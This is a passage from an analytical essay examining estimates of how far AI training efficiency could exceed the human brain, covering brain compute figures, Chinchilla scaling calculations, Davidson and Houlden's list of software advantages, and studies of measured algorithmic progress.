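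If a 1e27 run were enough for ASARA, the gap to human learning would be 3 OOMs. Such a gap measures a difference in learning efficiency only if the two learners end up equally capable. GPT-4's training used about 20 times lifetime learning compute, a gap of only 1.3 OOMs. But GPT-4 couldn't do an expert's job, so the small gap doesn't show that it learned almost as efficiently as a person. For the same reason, the claim that language models now learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people goes beyond the calculation behind it, which concerns a future model and assumes it will be as capable as a human.

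Assuming equal capability can also err in the other direction, by understating what models know. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that by early 2023 the best models had more general knowledge than any living person. Suppose it took 100 people to cover what a model knows. Their lifetimes would add up to 1e26 FLOP, and the gap from a 1e28 run would fall from 4 OOMs to 2. One possible reply is that ASARA only has to do AI research. If developers could save compute by leaving out unrelated subjects such as medieval history, that saving would itself be a gain in software efficiency. But this reply works only if models can do AI research without such broad knowledge, and nobody knows how much their research ability depends on it.

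### Is a FLOP in a data centre worth a FLOP in the brain?

Davidson and Houlden also assume that ASARA matches a human expert per unit of compute when it runs. This means that, on average, a FLOP in the data centre contributes as much to AI research as a FLOP in an expert's brain.

They defend this assumption by pointing to their definition of ASARA, which replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. Suppose the company has 1,000 human researchers and can run ASARA on 1e21 FLOP per second. If each human-equivalent uses 1e15 FLOP per second, the company can run a million of them, or 1,000 per researcher, which is close enough to 900. So the assumption makes the scenario consistent, but it isn't evidence about how efficient such an AI would be.

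Runtime compute affects the training comparison because a model that spends longer on each problem needs less training. *GATE* assumes that 2 OOMs of extra runtime compute can replace 1 OOM of training compute. If ASARA needed 100 times as much compute as a brain to do the same work, then bringing it down to the brain's level would take about ten times as much training, and the gap would be 5 OOMs instead of 4. For the hardest tasks, Epoch AI raises Carlsmith's figure by 1 to 2 OOMs because it expects AI to be less efficient than the brain. At *GATE*'s exchange rate, that would add 0.5 to 1 OOM to the gap.

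A different figure for the brain changes both sides of this comparison:

| Brain, FLOP per second | Lifetime learning, FLOP | Gap from a 1e28 run, OOMs | Human-equivalents on 1e21 FLOP per second, at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e12 | 1e21 | 7 | 1 billion |
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 6 | 100 million |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 4 | 1 million |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | −2 | 1 |

Varying the estimate of the brain's compute by 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in either direction, the width of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, gives the 2 to 6 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden use. But they say their range also covers uncertainty about ASARA's training compute. If that training compute is uncertain by even 1 OOM in either direction, the full range is 1 to 7 OOMs.

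The last column shows that if the brain uses 1e17 FLOP per second, the company could run only ten human-equivalents per researcher, too few to meet Davidson and Houlden's definition of ASARA. To meet it, ASARA would have to do an expert's work on 1e15 FLOP per second, a hundredth of what the brain uses. That runtime advantage would be worth about 1 OOM of training, so the gap would shrink from 2 OOMs to 1. If the brain uses 1e13, ASARA would be 100 times less efficient than a person at runtime, and the gap would grow from 6 OOMs to 7. The 7 is less certain, because Epoch AI thinks extra training can reduce runtime compute by only about 1 OOM. An error of 2 OOMs in the brain figure can therefore move the gap by about 3.

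### The case for a very cheap brain

The top rows of the table have some support. Some people think that software as good as the brain's would need very little hardware, which would make the gap larger. Carlsmith lists several such estimates. Eric Drexler noted in 2019 that a speech recognition system with roughly human accuracy ran on about 1e9 FLOP per second. If the same job takes up more than 0.1% of the brain, matching the whole brain would need 1e12 FLOP per second or less. A similar calculation for translation gives 1e13. Hans Moravec's older estimate, which scales up from the retina's detection of edges and motion, gives 1e12 to 1e15.

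Carlsmith finds it plausible that less than 1e13 is enough. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution also had to build the brain under constraints on volume, energy and growth that need not apply to a program. He finds the arguments for figures below his mechanistic range stronger than those for figures above it.

Still, estimates like Drexler's depend on what share of the brain does the same job as the program, which may not be a meaningful question. Carlsmith asks, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A transcription program produces the right words, but a listener's brain also picks up sarcasm and works out who is speaking. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible, using a large part of its resources.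 If he is right, no program could do those tasks with a tiny fraction of the brain's compute.

### Brains don't do FLOP

A more basic objection is that the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so a count of its FLOP may be meaningless. Carlsmith largely agrees. He looked for a clear and accepted sense of "the FLOP per second equivalent to the brain" and didn't find one.

His example is the MOS 6502, a simple processor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. The number of FLOP needed to do what the chip does depends on the level at which it is described. Simulating every transistor takes a very large number, simulating logic gates takes fewer, and rewriting the game takes fewer still, though each is a correct description of the same machine. Spikes and synapses are likewise one level of description of the brain, and nobody has shown that it is the right one.

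The lifetime calculation can still hold despite this, because it needs only a sufficient amount of compute. If 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to reproduce what a brain does, including how it learns, then 1e24 FLOP is enough to reproduce an expert's lifetime of learning, regardless of what the brain actually computes. If the true requirement is lower, the headroom is larger than the estimated 4 OOMs.

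If 1e15 FLOP per second is too low for the brain, the estimate overstates how far AI training lags behind human learning. One research group needed a large neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a single detailed model neuron. Simulating the whole brain this way would take about 1e21 FLOP per second. A lifetime of learning would then take 1e30 FLOP, and an AI trained with 1e28 would already be the more efficient learner. Carlsmith gives this result little weight, because the network had to predict individual spikes very precisely and a smaller one might be enough.

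### Evolution's share of the learning

Evolution shaped the structure, instincts and learning rules of a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years. One objection is therefore that 1e24 FLOP covers only the last stage of a much longer training run, and that comparing it with all of an AI's training is unfair. Counting evolution could add an enormous amount of compute. Cotra's guides to training compute include evolution, and the range Epoch AI takes from her report goes up to 1e41 FLOP. If the human total had to include anything close to that, AI training would be far more efficient than human learning.

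The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold much learned knowledge. Davidson and Houlden estimate that it holds about 1e9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The brain has at least 1e14 synapses, and one study that Carlsmith cites found that each stores about 5 bits. The genome could therefore specify at most about one part in 500,000 of what the synapses hold, so nearly everything an expert knows must come from the expert's own lifetime.

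This shows that evolution didn't store the knowledge in the genome, but evolution could still have contributed a lot. In the earlier example of digits generated by a cipher, a short key replaced an astronomical amount of computation. The genome could similarly save computation by specifying a very good learning algorithm, and 125 megabytes is plenty of room for one.

A better reply is that the compute needed to find an algorithm is separate from the compute needed to use it. Evolution's search produced the brain's algorithm, and each new child can use it without repeating that search. Likewise, the 1e28 FLOP for ASARA covers only its own training run, not the experiments that led to its design. A comparison that counted evolution for the child would also have to count decades of AI research for ASARA. Moreover, the ceiling concerns how efficient software could be, not how much compute it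 takes to discover. If a learner as efficient as a child can exist on a computer, the ceiling is at least that high, even if nobody ever finds it.

I think this answers the objection to the ceiling estimate. The objection still applies to forecasts that researchers will close the gap, because they may have to discover by experiment what evolution took so long to produce.

### From neurons to chips

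It is still unclear whether such a learner can exist on a computer, particularly on the chips that AI companies own. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory, bandwidth and everything else besides FLOP. He warns that his figures alone are not enough to determine which actual machines could match a brain.

Comparing memory gives a sense of how large the mismatch might be. Carlsmith's reference chip, Nvidia's V100, does up to 1e14 FLOP per second, so ten of them match a brain's 1e15. But if each synapse takes one byte, storing a brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips. The brain stores many connections and uses each one where it is stored, about once a second or less. A graphics processor (GPU) has little memory relative to the amount of arithmetic it can do, and it has to fetch numbers from that memory before using them. An algorithm that suits neurons could therefore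 leave most of a GPU's arithmetic units idle.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's hardware and software evolved together, which can't happen in a software-only intelligence explosion.

Chips have their own advantages, however. Many copies of an AI can share the memory that stores one network, which separate brains cannot do. This helps less if each copy has to keep learning on its own, as people do. Chips may also communicate faster. Christiano roughly estimates that the V100 moves data about 10 times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. Developers only have to match the brain's results, and an algorithm designed for GPUs might do that differently from the brain. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's physical constraints among the reasons to expect software to surpass it.

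Experience is another resource that a count of FLOP leaves out. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) stresses that people learn almost everything important by acting and seeing what happens, one step at a time, over about thirty years. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, made up for its inefficient learning by playing 44 million games in nine hours, which was possible only because a computer can simulate a board game with little compute. An AI that learned as much per FLOP as a person might still need the kind of experience a person needs. For AI research, that would include running experiments, which take additional compute.

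## Estimates of how far software could go beyond the brain

The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, so software that matched the efficiency of human learning could still improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much further it could go by listing seven advantages software could have over a person, giving each a range of factors, and multiplying the factors together.

| Advantage over a human learner | Factor | OOMs | Basis |
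|---|---|---|---|
| Enough training data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | A scaling law for language models |
| More of the data relevant | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Hours in the day |
| Better data quality | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
| No biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Guess |
| The best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Rough calculation from IQ |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
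| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |

Davidson said in an online discussion that he got the guesses by asking various people with relevant expertise how large each gain might be, then having others review the answers.

### The reasons behind the ranges

The estimate for relevant data comes from counting hours of learning. A machine learning expert spends at most 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning, so a learner that studied around the clock would get at least three times as much. A factor of 10 corresponds to an average of 2.4 hours a day since birth. The true factor may be higher, as the authors allow by writing "at least". Someone who had put 20,000 hours into the subject by the age of 30 would have spent under 8% of their life on it, which gives a factor of 13. But some of the other 92% was useful too, since a person has to learn to talk before they can study machine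 learning.

Data quality is much harder to quantify. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher than from a poor one, and AI could prepare better material still, including demonstrations of superhuman work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts or from things people have built. Developers can pay an expert to record how to design an experiment, but AI has to construct any examples above the ceiling itself, often by thinking for a long time, which uses scarce compute. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. A developer that spends as much compute making the data as training on it loses half of the efficiency gain.

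Three biological constraints appear on the list:

- Signals travel slowly through the brain, which limits the algorithms it can run.
- The brain can't share weights, meaning it can't use the same learned numbers in different parts of the network. An image network can learn to detect an edge once and apply that everywhere in the picture.
- A synapse changes according to what happens near it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts every weight according to its effect on the final error.

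Language models already share weights and learn by gradient descent, yet Davidson and Houlden expect ASARA's training to be about 10,000 times less efficient than a human's. Those two features therefore can't add much efficiency on their own. Any gain has to come from combining them with whatever makes the brain efficient, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

The estimate from human variation is based on the assumption that combining the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, could add more than 100 IQ points. It also uses a rough calculation that doubling the compute in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 points. A gain of 100 points therefore takes about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. The lower end of the range, a factor of 3, corresponds to about 48 points. The estimate has some basis in data, but it extrapolates from differences among ordinary people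 to minds far more able than anyone who has lived.

The case for a better learning algorithm is that evolution searches blindly and leaves bad designs in place, such as the giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. AI could also write a learning algorithm far too complicated to fit in the genome. None of this is a reason to choose 30 over 300, and one critic asked why the figure couldn't be 3 million. Davidson replied that this item was in effect a catch-all for every other possible improvement, and agreed that it was especially ungrounded.

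Copies of an AI could coordinate more efficiently than a team of people, who have to explain things to each other in words. The copies could exchange their activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. The paper suggests a factor of 3 to 10 for better coordination but gives no calculation.

### The brain in the Chinchilla scaling law

Training data has the widest range, and its upper end comes from the language-model scaling law introduced earlier. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted that law to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla. The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 training tokens per parameter.

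Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's roughly 1e14 synapses as parameters, and assume it takes in one data point per second for thirty years, or 1e9 in total. That is one data point for every 100,000 parameters. If the law held for brains, a much smaller network with somewhat more data could do equally well for far less compute. The saving takes four steps to work out:

1. **The brain's loss.** With N = 1e14 and D = 1e9, the law gives 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.240 = 2.937. Almost all of the avoidable loss, the part above 1.69, comes from the shortage of data.
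2. **The best balance.** Training costs about 6ND FLOP. For a given loss, the cost is lowest when a 1% increase in N helps as much as a 1% increase in D. This happens when 0.34 times the size term equals 0.28 times the data term, so the avoidable loss of 1.247 should split into 0.563 and 0.684.
3. **The cheapest model.** Solving 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.563 gives N = 2.5e8. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.684 gives D = 8.4e9.
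4. **The saving.** The brain's training cost is 6 × 1e14 × 1e9 = 6e23 FLOP, and the small model's is 1.3e19. The ratio is about 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs.

The authors first estimated a saving of over 5 OOMs from a graph, and code by Tamay Besiroglu then gave 4.5. The 4.7 figure differs only because it uses rounded exponents, and the law's unrounded exponents (0.3392 and 0.2849) give 4.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit had stopped too early, and they estimated new constants, which also give 4.7.

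The result depends more on the inputs. The saving would be 5.7 orders of magnitude with 1e15 synapses, and 3.9 with ten data points per second.

The brain is also far outside the range of the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to 16 billion parameters on at least 5 billion tokens, so the brain is about 6,000 times the size of their largest model and has a fifth of the data in their smallest training run. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly for the five runs with the least data for their size, all below 0.4 tokens per parameter, predicting better results than they achieved. The brain has only 0.00001 tokens per parameter, so a language model with its dimensions might do even worse than the formula predicts, which would make the saving larger.

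### What does it mean to equate a brain with so small a model?

The small model would have a sixth of GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and need about 1/150 of its training compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes GPT-2's writing as grammatical but essentially meaningless. Nobody thinks a model even weaker than GPT-2 could match a human expert.

Comparing the brain with Chinchilla gives an equally odd result. Training Chinchilla took 5.9e23 FLOP, almost exactly the brain's 6e23. According to the law, a lifetime's compute in the right proportions would produce a language model from 2022. A learner with the brain's proportions would need about 5 OOMs more compute to match Chinchilla. So the saving is similar whether one holds performance or compute fixed, and in both cases the law greatly underestimates the brain.

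What the law really describes is a transformer with the brain's dimensions, trained on one token per second. People learn much more than that from a second of experience. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain might scale quite differently, and their lower figure of 10 allows for this. But the law can still be used to see how the saving would change if each second were worth more than one token. The table assumes that a synapse is worth one parameter and that the exponents stay the same:

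| Tokens that one second is worth | Compute for a transformer to match the person, FLOP | Saving from rebalancing the brain, OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3e19 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 3e24 | 2.3 |
| 120,000 | 1e28 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4e29 | 0.4 |

The better the brain learns from data, the less its shortage of data limits it, and the less rebalancing would help. The row for 1e28 FLOP matters most, because Davidson and Houlden assume that much compute for training ASARA. If a transformer needs 1e28 FLOP to match a person, each second of the person's experience is worth about 120,000 tokens, and rebalancing saves only 0.9 OOMs.

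The total of 8.7 OOMs combines two estimates based on conflicting assumptions about how efficiently people learn. The estimate of 4 OOMs from ASARA to the brain is based on people learning far more efficiently than AI, but the estimate of 4.7 OOMs beyond the brain is based on people learning no more from a data point than a transformer does. Using the same assumption in both calculations puts a rebalanced brain about 5 OOMs beyond ASARA.

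The estimated saving of 0.9 OOMs is no more certain than the assumption about synapses. If each synapse were equivalent to about 900 parameters, the brain would be more oversized for its data and the saving would rise to 3.6 OOMs. The paper's range of 1 to 5 OOMs is therefore reasonable, but the top end holds only if the brain learns from data about as poorly as a language model does.

The brain may also not be badly balanced. The Chinchilla law shows how to spend limited compute when data is plentiful, and people are in nearly the opposite position. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the brain would need roughly 10,000 times a lifetime's data to fit the law, though at 20 tokens per parameter and one data point per second it would need 2 million times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats learning from limited data with plenty of compute as a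 separate problem, in which a developer can use extra compute to repeat the data, enlarge the model or change how strongly training discourages overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the Chinchilla law assumes every token is new. They find that beyond a certain amount of repetition, compute is better spent on a larger model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that large models can keep improving on just 200 million tokens if training discourages overfitting strongly enough. Combining several such models did as well as the standard method would with 5.17 times as much data.

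A very large network may be a sensible way to learn from one short life. A smaller network would save compute only if it could get five to eight lifetimes of experience, which might be easier for an AI than for a person.

### Adding up the list

The lower ends of the seven ranges add up to 4 orders of magnitude and the upper ends to 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper total to 10, because 14 seems extremely high to them and some of the gains may overlap. They also say that freedom from biological constraints and a better learning algorithm could each add more than the upper end of its range.

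The paper originally gave the sum as 4 to 12. A reader pointed out in a forum comment that the upper ends add up to 14. Davidson corrected the sum but did not change the 10 used for the results.

The same reader doubted that 14 is extreme, noting that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than what evolution had produced, whereas the software gains start from the brain. He also pointed to energy efficiency, where physics leaves room for about 6 OOMs of improvement over the brain. He thought a top end of 16 would also be reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

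The paper also argues for caution because the largest gain on record at the time was 2 OOMs in three years, for matching GPT-2. The reader pointed out that this was a downward gain, while the list covers upward ones. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument.

Adding all the lower ends or all the upper ends gives misleading extremes, because it assumes that every item is at the same end of its range. If each gain is instead equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, and the seven are independent, the total averages 8.9 OOMs with a standard deviation of 1.4. About 90% of draws fall between 6.6 and 11.2, and a total near 4 or 14 almost never occurs. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the training data item.

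The guesses probably aren't independent, though. If the people Davidson asked were too optimistic about one gain, they may have been too optimistic about all of them. Shared errors like this would leave the average at 8.9 but make the extremes much more likely. If all seven items were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would double to 2.9.

Overlap is different because it also lowers the average. Replacing the brain's local learning rule with gradient descent both removes a biological constraint and improves the learning algorithm. Some of the mutations that make people cleverer presumably improve the brain's learning algorithm too. A well-designed course is better partly because it leaves out what the student doesn't need, so it improves both quality and relevance.

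In the extreme case of overlap, constraints, variation and the learning algorithm would all be the same gain, relevance would be part of quality, and only the widest range in each group would count. The upper ends would then add up to 10.5 OOMs, close to the authors' 10, but the lower ends would add up to only 2.4, and the average would drop from 8.9 to 6.5. The authors lowered the top of their range for double counting and left the bottom at 4, although overlap would reduce both.

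Some of the listed gains may also overlap with the gains needed to reach human efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than new algorithms, may account for most software progress so far. If so, better data would probably also help close the gap between ASARA and the brain. Some of the improvement in data quality would then be counted twice, once in reaching human efficiency and again in going beyond it.

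### Do the items belong in one sum?

Factors multiply only if they apply to the same quantity, which here is supposed to be training efficiency. The items on data fit this well, because under the Chinchilla law, if each data point becomes ten times as useful, a well-balanced model of the same size needs a tenth as much data and so a tenth of the training compute.

Better coordination doesn't fit on the list, because it makes a group of trained systems more productive without reducing the compute needed to train any one of them. Ord distinguishes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips supply more and more AI labour, from growth in intelligence itself, and better coordination belongs to the former. It could still speed up AI research a great deal, but a forecaster who includes it should also include other ways to get more from trained systems, such as using less compute to run them,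 which the list leaves out.

The biological constraints are partly hardware constraints. Signals move faster through a chip than through a brain, which saves time but doesn't reduce the FLOP needed for training. The extra speed counts as a software gain only where it allows an algorithm that the brain couldn't run. Human variation also partly reflects hardware if some of the differences between people come from having more neurons. A brain with twice as many neurons, all equally active, would use about twice the compute, so any extra ability that came from this wouldn't be a gain in efficiency.

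*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses several of the same arguments, including the shortage of data and the lack of weight sharing, but concludes only that the best algorithms would probably be "far beyond 10x" as efficient as the brain on most tasks. That is compatible with a gain of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, but also with a gain of 2 orders of magnitude.

### Forethought's two totals

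The February 2025 essay by Davidson and colleagues puts the distance to the ceiling at 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13. The August paper by Davidson and Houlden puts it at 6 to 16, which has a midpoint of 11. Three changes account for the difference:

| | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| February total, from an imagined GPT-6 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| First training run of 1e28 FLOP instead of 1e29 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
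| Gap to the brain uncertain by 2 OOMs either way | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Top of the range beyond the brain lowered from 12 to 10 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| August total, from ASARA | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Only the last change concerns the ceiling. The other two concern the starting point and how sure the authors are of its distance from the brain. Measured from the brain, the midpoint of the estimated ceiling fell by only 1 OOM, from 8 to 7. The February essay took its range of 4 to 12 OOMs from a forthcoming paper by Davidson, so the upper figure probably contains the same addition error that the forum reader caught. If the 12 were corrected to 14, the February total would have been 9 to 19 OOMs.

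The August midpoint of 11 OOMs also depends on treating the brain inconsistently and counting some gains more than once. If the same brain is used throughout, the distance from ASARA to a rebalanced brain is about 5 OOMs. Data quality adds 1.5 on average, and the items on the brain's algorithm add 1.2 when counted as one gain. The total, excluding coordination, is about 8 OOMs. It could be nearly 3 OOMs higher if each synapse is worth hundreds of parameters, and higher still if the items overlap less than assumed here.

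## What measured algorithmic progress says about the room left

Researchers have measured how fast AI software has improved so far, whereas comparisons with the brain depend on guesses about what software might one day do. A forecaster could try to estimate the ceiling from those measurements by extending the trend or looking for signs that it is slowing.

### How to measure a gain in efficiency

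The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a score and track how much training compute is needed to reach it. In 2020 two OpenAI researchers retrained well-known image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Few models reach exactly the same score, so later studies fitted a formula to many models at once. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers in 2022 and found a halving time of 9 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, in amounts that grow exponentially with the year Y:

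loss = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y−Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y−Y₀)).

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. The formula leaves out the irreducible loss, which they couldn't estimate precisely from their data. In the best fit, the required compute halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.4).

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one improvement from a modern training method and measure how much more compute they then need to reach the same loss. Unlike a trend line, this can show which improvements the gains came from.

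### Recent estimates are higher and less certain

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. It then assumes that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the software. Comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe gives an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

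The value of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using one family at a time gives algorithmic progress of 4, 5 or 20 times a year, and the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. A low k means adding compute raises capability only slightly, so the same improvement in software counts as more orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's February 2026 review of such estimates gives a best guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led the two studies just described, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One problem is that trend lines often rest on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A trend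 line through those two models would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year.

Ho and colleagues' formula also treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while improvements shared across the field raised efficiency only by a factor of 7.5 over the period it covers. A developer at the back could gain almost 2 OOMs by copying the leader, without bringing the best software any closer to the ceiling.

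Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents.

These are the costs of running a model, and they reflect chips and profit margins as well as software. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year, which leaves a factor of about 9 for everything else. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues find that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. According to Tadepalli, they estimate that algorithms account for about 3-fold a year among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

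Roodman and Bye also find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. It could also mean that software is approaching the least compute needed for that score.

### Where did the gains come from?

At Ho and colleagues' rate, language model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, investigates which innovations were responsible.

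The researchers began with ablations on a small transformer, varying the activation function, the representation of word order, the normalisation of internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the earlier leading design for language models, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. Other papers suggest a further factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 from better datasets and 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

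Most of the missing gains seem to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. To test this, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters on the same web text. They took the irreducible loss to be 1.9 and fitted a curve to each design, where C is training compute:

- **Transformer:** loss − 1.9 = 86.2/C^0.093
- **LSTM:** loss − 1.9 = 39.7/C^0.067

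The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, because its exponent is larger. At 1.3e22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would give a 352-fold advantage.

The other scale-dependent change was the move to Chinchilla scaling. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling rules, developers put most extra compute into larger models, but the Chinchilla results showed that they should increase data as fast as model size. This change increased efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, or 3.5 OOMs. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total, measured in OOMs.

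The extrapolation extends to a 2023 budget 4 to 5 orders of magnitude above the largest experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the results at 1e16 FLOP held fixed, the total would be between 485 and 35,860. Better tuning might also help LSTMs, whose scaling few people have studied. Scale can't explain all of the progress either, since Ho points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute.

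The older data don't establish whether algorithms change how steeply the loss falls with scale. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas that include such a change, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

### Why scale matters when the chips are fixed

The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so a developer whose compute stays the same gets none of that growth. Suppose a company trains mixture-of-experts transformers with a larger compute budget every year and never changes the algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that the company's software would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. At 1e16 FLOP, the efficiency gain over the whole period may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

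The historical trend therefore probably overstates how fast software would have improved on fixed chips. The implications for the ceiling are less clear. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes pools of algorithms that become available as compute grows. More compute makes a scale-dependent improvement easier to notice, because even a crude version beats a well-tuned rival. Developers who stop at 1e27 FLOP would still have access to methods that nobody could usefully test at 1e19, so small past gains at 1e19 don't show that there is little room for improvement at 1e27.

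According to the fitted curves, a transformer trained with ASARA's assumed 1e28 FLOP would match an LSTM trained with about 7e33 FLOP. That is an upward gain of nearly 6 OOMs, most of it from one change of architecture. The figure is very unreliable because it extrapolates about 10 OOMs beyond the experiments. But it means that one more discovery of this kind could provide 6 OOMs, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, and the trend would give no advance sign of it.

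Nobody knows whether another such discovery exists. Ho suspects that innovations this large are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already. He adds that AI systems far better at research than people might still find one.

### Better data and one-off optimisation

Past gains would be a poor guide to the future if they came from sources that are running out, and data may be one of those sources. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with combinations of them. At 1e19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

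Most of the datasets are selections from the same web crawl, so the gain comes largely from better filtering. Patel and Han describe this as using up a finite stock. They also think filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and poor text.

Their results also show that separate gains can combine to less than their product. The gains of 12 and 3.7 multiply to 44, but the 2025 recipe and dataset together were only about 15 times as efficient as their 2019 counterparts. Similarly, the individual gains in the ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* multiply to 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. In both cases, the combined gain in OOMs was about 70% of the sum of the individual gains. If the seven gains on Davidson and Houlden's list combined no better than these did, their average total of 8.9 OOMs would shrink to about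 6.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, is another source of apparent progress. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an early Google language model, with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on BERT itself. Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't let a developer with a fixed budget go beyond the best model it could already train. It therefore contributes to the downward limit, not the upward one.

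Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues more broadly that language models have not had years of exponential algorithmic progress. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. Much other work makes training run well on particular chips, and the gains from this have hard limits. A developer can't use more than 100% of a chip's arithmetic capacity or store a number in less than one bit. Developers keep finding new gains of this kind because they keep changing their chips and enlarging their models. On a fixed stock of chips, such gains would become scarcer.

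Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimisation and 8 to data.

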